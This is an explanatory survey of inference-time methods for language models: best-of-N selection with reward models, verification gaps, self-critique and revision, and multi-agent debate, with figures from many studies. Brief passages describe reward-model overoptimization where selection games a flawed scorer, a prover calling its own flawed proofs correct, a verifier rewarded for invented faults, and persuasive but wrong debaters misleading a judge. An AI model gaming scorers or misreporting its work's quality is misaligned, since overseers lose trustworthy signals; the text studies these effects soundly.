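A *reward model* is a network that reads a request and a response and computes a score. To train one, engineers usually show people pairs of responses and record which they prefer. They then adjust the network until the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people prefer, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula. In *best-of-N*, the system samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

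As N grows, the chosen responses become less typical of the original model. The usual measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It averages, over the responses that the new procedure returns, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become than it was under the original model. The standard expression for best-of-N is

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

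To derive it, let u be the share of the original model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary sample, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the highest of N samples, u has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the expression above.

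Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the model almost never produces the same response twice, which is usually true of long texts but often false for short answers.

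Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of N responses beats one fresh sample, as ranked by the scorer, with probability at most N/(N + 1). This limit is 91% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100, so larger values of N can add very little by this measure. However, they favour responses with more extreme scores, where a flawed reward model can do harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, selected responses with the small models, and scored the winners with the large one. As N increased, the true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the curve fitted

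true gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

Ordinary noise in the scores does not explain why quality falls. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. If the two have equal variance, half of a high-scoring response's expected advantage in score comes from quality and half from error. Picking higher-scoring responses would still improve true quality, but more slowly than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors were distributed differently or some other effect was also present.

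A reward model may badly overrate a rare kind of response. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is empty but sounds confident, and that the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-10 will return such a response about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 over 99% of the time. The search games the scorer even though nothing in the system is trying to cheat.

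*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed in theory that this kind of gaming can arise from best-of-N itself. The paper proves that best-of-N can be optimal with the right N if the original model is likely enough to produce good responses, but that the method suffers from gaming when N is large.

The right N should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request, then the average gain is at most

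σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M comes from the number of responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of which are relevant to the request. The best of that many draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Searching harder than this cannot help, because the comparisons contain no information about other responses. Real reward models generalise to responses they have never seen, so this limit may not hold exactly for them.

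Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain, with N up to 8,192, closely followed the square root of log M. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model, but the square root was clearly better for the larger ones. Returns diminish very quickly under either formula. Aouad and colleagues found the best N by looking at the true scores, so engineers would have more trouble finding it in practice.

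### The generation-verification gap

If a model selects among its own candidates, it can only gain by recognising good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from model f. A model g marks those answers, and a rule w turns the marks into weights, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". If f[w(g)] denotes the reweighted answers, the *generation-verification gap* is

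gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

If 60% of a model's answers are correct before filtering and 66% are correct after, the gap is 6 percentage points. In self-improvement, the same model generates and checks the answers. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the maximum possible improvement. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however well it checks its answers.

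Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and checked each answer once. They measured the gap, which is how much accuracy improves when a model selects among its own answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models could not improve themselves. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama-2 with 7 billion had gaps of zero or less for nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more stable methods, such as reasoning first and then giving a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with training computation, but the absolute gap did not. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation.

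Pairing different models as generator and checker helps explain this. A larger checker widened the gap when the generator was held fixed, while a larger generator narrowed it when the checker was held fixed, because its mistakes were harder to spot. Using a bigger model to check its own output combines both effects, so the absolute gap can grow or shrink.

There was almost no gap on trivia questions. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. Their Sudoku result is more surprising, because a filled-in grid is usually much easier to check than to produce. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, so a task that is easy to check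 in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

Different ways of checking catch different mistakes. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. But when Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on answers the models had generated and filtered themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, perhaps because they had rejected answers that were correct but unusual.

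### Choosing who checks whom

Song's models date from 2024 and earlier and were not trained as assistants. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason at length, on nine benchmarks. They compared how models checked their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, they also ran 144 solver-checker pairs with up to ten attempts per problem. The prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts.

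Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different model family and smallest when it checked its own. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. The gain shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Mathematics and logic benefited more than other subjects.

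Part of this may be because a strong model that checks other families is often checking weaker solvers, which have more room to improve. Verifier gain does not correct for that difference, as Song's relative gap does. The rise in wrongly accepted answers is harder to explain by room to improve, though a strong solver's mistakes may also be more convincing.

Lu and colleagues' other explanation for the newest models is that they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But such phrases are weak evidence of actual checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer.

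### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

The near-zero gap on trivia seems to conflict with a newer study, *The Future of Facts*. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, so that they could control exactly what a model had seen. They fine-tuned eight models on several wordings of each fact and tested them after each pass through the data. The models consistently learned to confirm the right answer, and to reject a plausible wrong one, before they could produce the right answer. With enough training, most models' ability to produce the answer caught up with their ability to confirm it.

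Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a checker would do little to remove outdated answers.

In tests on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, recent commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not recall somewhat better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known ones.

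In Davidson's main tests, the experimenters supply the wrong answer, whereas in Song's study the checker has to reject wrong answers that the same model has just produced, presumably because the model gave them a high probability. A model may therefore be able to recognise many facts and still be poor at filtering its own guesses.

### Does learning to check also improve solving?

Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in two separate ways. One version earned rewards for solving the problems. The other earned rewards only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. Both had 1,000 training steps. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

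| Model size | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to check | Tokens per answer (solve / check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 |

The models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as the others, with much shorter answers. Chen and colleagues think these models do less pointless rechecking. The computation needed for training did not fall by the same proportion, because the system had to generate solutions before the model could judge them.

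Training to solve improved checking much less, at least in the smaller models. When the models judged solutions by another model, training to solve changed the smallest one's accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to check raised it to 62.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model became worse at judging after training to solve. But the 7-billion-parameter model reached 68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to check, so the asymmetry almost disappeared at that size. In both kinds of training, the rewards depended on an answer key, so the experiment does not show whether a model could learn to check equally well from its own verdicts.

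## Criticising and revising one's own answer

A judge that rejects a program usually gives reasons as well as a score, but most selection methods use only the score. In *self-critique*, a model writes an assessment of its own answer and then uses it to revise the answer.

### Draft, critique, revise

The cycle needs three prompts. In the first, the system asks the model to answer a question. In the second, it gives the model the question and the answer and asks what is wrong with the answer. In the third, it adds the criticism and asks for a new version. The system repeats the last two steps until the model finds no fault or a set number of rounds has passed.

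*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model then criticises the loop as slow, recommends the formula n(n + 1)/2, and revises the function to use it.

A fresh sample starts from the question alone, whereas a revision also starts from the previous draft. If only one line of a long solution is wrong, changing that line may be much easier than writing a whole correct solution from scratch. But starting from a draft can also make the result worse. In the ParaThinker experiment, the more of their own failed solution models had to continue from, the worse they did. Revision also takes more compute than it seems to, because one round needs three model calls, enough for three fresh samples, and the later calls have to process the earlier text as well.

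### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

Revision can lower a model's accuracy even when the model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it then fixes a quarter of the 40 wrong answers and spoils a fifth of the 60 right ones, it gains 10 correct answers and loses 12, so its accuracy falls to 58%.

If a is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

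new accuracy = a + (1 − a)·f − a·s

Revision helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At 60% accuracy, f has to be more than 1.5 times s, and at 90% more than nine times s, because few wrong answers are left to fix. With the rates in the example, revision would raise a weaker model's accuracy from 40% to 47%.

If the two rates stayed the same, further rounds would move accuracy towards f/(f + s), which is 56% here, whatever the initial accuracy. In practice the rates probably change, since the model corrects the easiest mistakes first.

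### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it for up to four rounds, with no extra training. The model revises with all its earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt, and the system returns the last version. Madaan and colleagues tested this on seven tasks. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given keywords rose from 15% to 45%, and its preference score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

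GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor critiques limited the gain. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than five points.

Faulty critiques also caused most of the 35 failures that Madaan and colleagues examined in mathematics and in making programs faster. The critique proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of these failures and misidentified the error's location in 33%. In only 6%, the critique was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

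People preferred one refined output to all four fresh ChatGPT samples, so the gain did not come only from having several tries. The comparison was not at equal compute, though, since three rounds of refinement take seven calls and four samples take four. People may also prefer an output that is no more correct. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement cites a study of literary translation in which refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, while improvements in faithfulness to the original meaning were smaller and less consistent.

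Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in the same year, carries written feedback from one attempt at a task to the next. In its published gains on reasoning questions, the system used the correct answers to decide when to stop, and most users don't have those answers.

### Taking away the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the correct answers. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

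| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | One round without key | Two rounds without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

If the system revises with access to an answer key, it stops as soon as an answer is correct, so it can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

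Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the mathematics questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in the common-sense test looked somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of those options.

The size of the loss depended on the wording of the critique prompt. After one round, Llama-2's mathematics score fell from 62% to between 43.5% and 58% across three prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% on a sample of 200 questions, where the smallest loss amounts to a single question. For the stronger models, the results are therefore better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm.

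Huang and colleagues also retested the keyword task from Self-Refine. With the original prompts, refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, one call scored 81.8%, and refinement then lowered the score to 75.1%. Much of the original gain had apparently come from requirements that only the critique prompt spelled out.

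Models do correct some mistakes unaided. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often recovered before finishing the answer. A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model generated itself, because the model assigned enough probability to its own error to write it.

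### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this ability into Gemini 1.5 Flash. The obvious method is to collect cases where the model turned a wrong answer into a right one and fine-tune on them. Their own method, SCoRe, did much better on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. All the figures are percentages of the whole set:

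| Version | First answer right | Fixed | Spoiled | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned on successful corrections | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

Training data made up only of successful corrections includes no right answers that the model should leave alone. When Kumar and colleagues added such answers, the models spoiled far fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones. One version neither spoiled nor fixed any. Another difficulty is that the training data contains the model's mistakes from before fine-tuning, and it makes different ones afterwards.

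SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Without this stage, the model tends to learn to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

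Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore adds an extra α to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α. Training uses an answer key, but the model has to revise without one afterwards.

Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

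The benefit looks smaller against a model trained only to give one good answer. That model scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over fresh samples gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. This is a fairer test than most, although matching the number of solutions leaves out the compute needed to read the first attempts. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision.

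### Proof writers and proof checkers

A written proof has no final answer to check against an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

To train that verifier, mathematicians marked sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and theirs, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right mark even if it invented the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement too. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose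 from 0.85 to 0.96. Some of that rise could reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts, because the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the training signal.

They then trained a proof writer to produce a proof followed by its own assessment. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the assessment)

A model that submits a worthless proof and claims it is perfect scores 0. If it accurately describes the proof's faults instead, it scores 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

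For the hardest contest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average marks. It then pairs each proof with eight of its critiques, preferably ones that report a fault, and writes a revised proof for each pair. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The starting pool alone requires 4,096 checks per problem, and the contest results don't separate the effect of revision from the effect of this much sampling and checking.

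*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call a Gemini base model. In the flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026), the verifier passes a correct solution to the output and sends one that needs minor fixes to the reviser.

Aletheia separates the finished solution from the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues found that, with suitable prompts, this helps the model recognise flaws it missed while writing. They suggest the model may miss these flaws because training rewards guessing and bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

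Human graders gave Aletheia 93% overall on 30 olympiad-style problems. It beat Deep Think with the same base model, even when Deep Think used more computation, although Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation exactly. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Returning no solution can be useful when a mathematician has to check every result.

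The verifier can still miss errors. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions were unpublished at the time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares a valid Aletheia proof of one FirstProof problem with an invalid one. The invalid proof contains a well-hidden fatal error, which GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting precisely.

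### Adding revisions to the pool

Self-Refine replaces the old answer with the new one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) instead makes revisions compete with the original winner. It starts with five programs per problem. Before seeing them, the model adds criteria for that problem to a fixed list. It then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or, if there isn't enough evidence to tell, unknown for each program.

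If every program scores poorly, or too many judgements are unknown, the model writes up to three more: a repair of the top program, a repair of the runner-up, and a new solution with a different approach. New programs must compile and pass the public tests. The system then ranks those that pass against the original winner, using the same criteria. Hidden tests determine whether the final choice is correct.

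On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, all five of Gemma's first programs failed on 117 problems. The method recovered a correct program for 18 of these, or 15.38%. Qwen's first programs all failed on 215 problems, and the method recovered seven, or 3.26%, whereas selection alone would have recovered none for either model.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the critiques. One of the three extra programs is written from scratch, and the new programs were allowed up to 8,192 tokens, twice the 4,096 allowed for the first five. Some of the recoveries may be the result of trying again, and there was no control group that received three more ordinary samples under the same limits to test this.

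The system also still chose wrong programs when correct ones were available. With Gemma, this happened on 18 problems where the first five programs included a correct one, equal to the number of recoveries. Compared with a method that only ranked the first five, accuracy rose from 87.58% to 88.91% for Gemma and from 78.58% to 79.53% for Qwen. Across both models and eight benchmarks, the new method did better in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three.

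### When a critique adds information

A critique that a model writes from the question and the draft alone can help only by making better use of what the model could already work out, because it adds no new data about the problem. Running a program or a proof checker does add new data.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that writes proofs for the proof checker Coq. When Coq rejects a proof, Aria passes the error message and the unproved goal to a "fixer" model, which revises the proof and submits it again. In about 380 hours, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of the Iris project, with no human help after the start. Aria also rewrites accepted proofs to improve their style, and Coq checks each rewrite and rejects any that breaks the proof.

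Explicit constraints can make self-critique useful even without an external tool. A model can check a sentence against a list of required words more easily than it can find a subtle mistake in its own algebra. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which unaided self-correction remained somewhat useful for checkable constraints, but not for open-ended reasoning. Still, stating the constraints clearly in the first prompt may work better than checking them later, as it did in the keyword task.

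*AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better once they knew where the error was, so even partial information can help. This fits the Self-Refine failures, most of which came from bad critiques and very few from bad rewriting.

A separately trained critic can find faults that the writer misses, but it needs correct judgements to learn from. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier first learned from mathematicians' marks. After that training, one model could both write and check proofs, and the contest runs used a single model for both. In the last two rounds of training, labels from repeated verification and meta-verification entirely replaced the mathematicians' marks. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

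## Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, several instances of a model read each other's answers, so each one sees ideas and mistakes that its own attempt did not contain, whereas in self-critique a model sees only its own draft. Researchers use "debate" for two designs. In *peer debate*, the instances exchange answers, revise them and then vote. In *judged debate*, two instances argue for rival answers and a judge picks the winner.

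### Peer debate and judged debate

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard form of peer debate in 2023. Each instance, usually called an agent, first answers the question alone. In every later round, it reads the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes a majority vote. Du and colleagues reported gains over a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

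Suppose three agents answer 36, 36 and 42, and the correct answer is 42. A majority vote returns 36. In a debate, the two agents who answered 36 read the third agent's working and may recognise that it is right and switch. But the third agent also reads theirs and may give up the correct answer because it is outnumbered.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters take turns arguing for rival answers, and a judge decides who argued better. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would let the judge settle questions it could not answer alone. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to interactive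 proofs in computer science, where a checker with little computing power can verify claims from a far more powerful prover.

The evidence for judged debate is clearest when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports that when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, the judge did better with debate than when answering directly. On other tasks the results were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit. Because debaters can quote from a hidden article, comparing debate with a judge who answers alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the opposing arguments and how much from the quotations.

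Persuasive debaters may also mislead a judge. Parmar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, as evidence that debate can do harm when a debater is persuasive but wrong. This could be consistent with the paper's title, since a method that helps on average can still fail badly on some questions. Parmar and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which one turn of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The two 2024 trials used models much weaker than current ones.

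### How much of the gain comes from voting

A peer debate produces several answers and also lets the agents communicate, and either could explain why it beats a single answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by taking a vote before any agent had read another's answer. They used five copies of a small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. These are the average accuracies:

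| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| One central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote did best on average for both models, even though it needed fewer answers than any of the debates. Longer debates usually did worse than shorter ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about as well with a vote as with debate on the two tests Choi and colleagues tried.

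Qwen's higher average with voting than with debate came entirely from arithmetic, where voting raised its score to 99% and a two-round debate lowered it to 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with the two-round debate. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of a debate. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent counts how many agents (including itself) gave each answer, and adds the counts to its weights:

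new weight of answer k = old weight of answer k + number of agents who gave answer k

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If three answer correctly, which is the average, the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance stays at 60%. If four do, it rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the chance remains 60%.

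In general, let p be an agent's current chance of being right, W its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads are also right with probability p on average, its expected chance after the update is

(pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

When copies of a model debate, each agent's chance of being right is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A single debate can raise or lower that chance, but adding rounds does not raise it on average.

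Exchanging answers can make the vote slightly worse. In the example, a vote over the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, a vote over their new answers is right 66.7% of the time, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. All five agents have added the same counts to their weights, so they are now more likely to be wrong together, and voting helps most when errors are independent.

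The result requires each agent to have the same average belief as the agents it reads. This condition holds when identical agents all read each other, and when an agent reads only its own answers, which is a form of self-critique. The condition can fail when agents are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, although Choi and colleagues found that accuracy in such a debate still changed little. When the agents are different models, one agent's belief can drift towards that of the others, but the team's pooled belief may still be a martingale.

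The update rule is a much stronger assumption. Under it, an agent adds the same amount to an answer's weight whether the argument for it is excellent or absurd. Debate is supposed to work because agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, and this rule assumes they can't. The theorem therefore shows that a successful debate needs agents that move towards right answers more readily than towards wrong ones.

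To show how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing an answer once it was right. Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. Real systems have no answer key, so the researchers also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in another they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These versions averaged between 74.4% and 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote at 76.9%.

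The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. The arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with the theory. After three or five rounds in which every agent read all the others' work, the Qwen team was right 67% of the time, compared with 81.4% for one agent. Neutral updating can cancel the benefit of a vote, but it shouldn't push a team so far below its members' initial accuracy, so reading each other's work probably caused some of the drop.

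### Debate against nine independent samples

A two-round debate among five agents produces 15 answers, so a vote over five is not a comparison at equal compute. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of answers. They had three agents debate for three rounds, counting the independent first answers as a round, and compared the result with a vote over nine independent samples. The averages cover 23 open models, with 100 problems per test:

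| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three tests, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it lost to the vote on common sense. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because agents had to read each other's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long. With equal total tokens, the vote could have used more than nine samples.

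Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that may make debate look worse than it is. A debate's transcript grows each round, and for five models it filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with a larger window, debate's gap behind voting in one comparison shrank from 1.84 points to 0.06.

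The agents in this study did correct each other, changing wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right to wrong in 4.0%. Neutral updating does not predict this difference, but it may still be compatible with debate only tying with majority voting. If the majority is usually right, agents who follow it will become more accurate individually, but a majority vote taken before the debate already has that advantage. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat.

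### Does it matter what the other agents write?

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether the content of the other agents' answers helps. Ten copies of a model answered each question, revised twice and voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, it read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers and difficult university-level multiple-choice questions:

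| Model and test | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

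Self-correction beat debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens. The Llama differences could be due to chance, and only the first row is based on more than 100 problems. Reasoning about the wrong problem was at least as useful as reasoning about the right one in five of the six rows, although the wrong-problem reasoning may have prompted the models to use helpful arithmetic steps.

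The models failed in different ways. Qwen agents often converged on the previous round's most common answer, which they adopted 85.5% of the time on the multiple-choice test. Ministral agents did not converge on the mathematics test. After reading the other agents' responses, they abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time. At least one agent had the correct answer for 53% of the problems, but the team got only 20.7% right.

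These results don't contradict the earlier finding that unaided self-critique often fails. Every condition ended with a vote over ten answers, and the mathematics answers were limited to 350 tokens, so a second turn may have helped agents finish their working. The debate was also rather poor, because Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the most confident agents first and, to save space, cut each argument to about 140 tokens, which could remove the key step other agents needed to learn from a proof.

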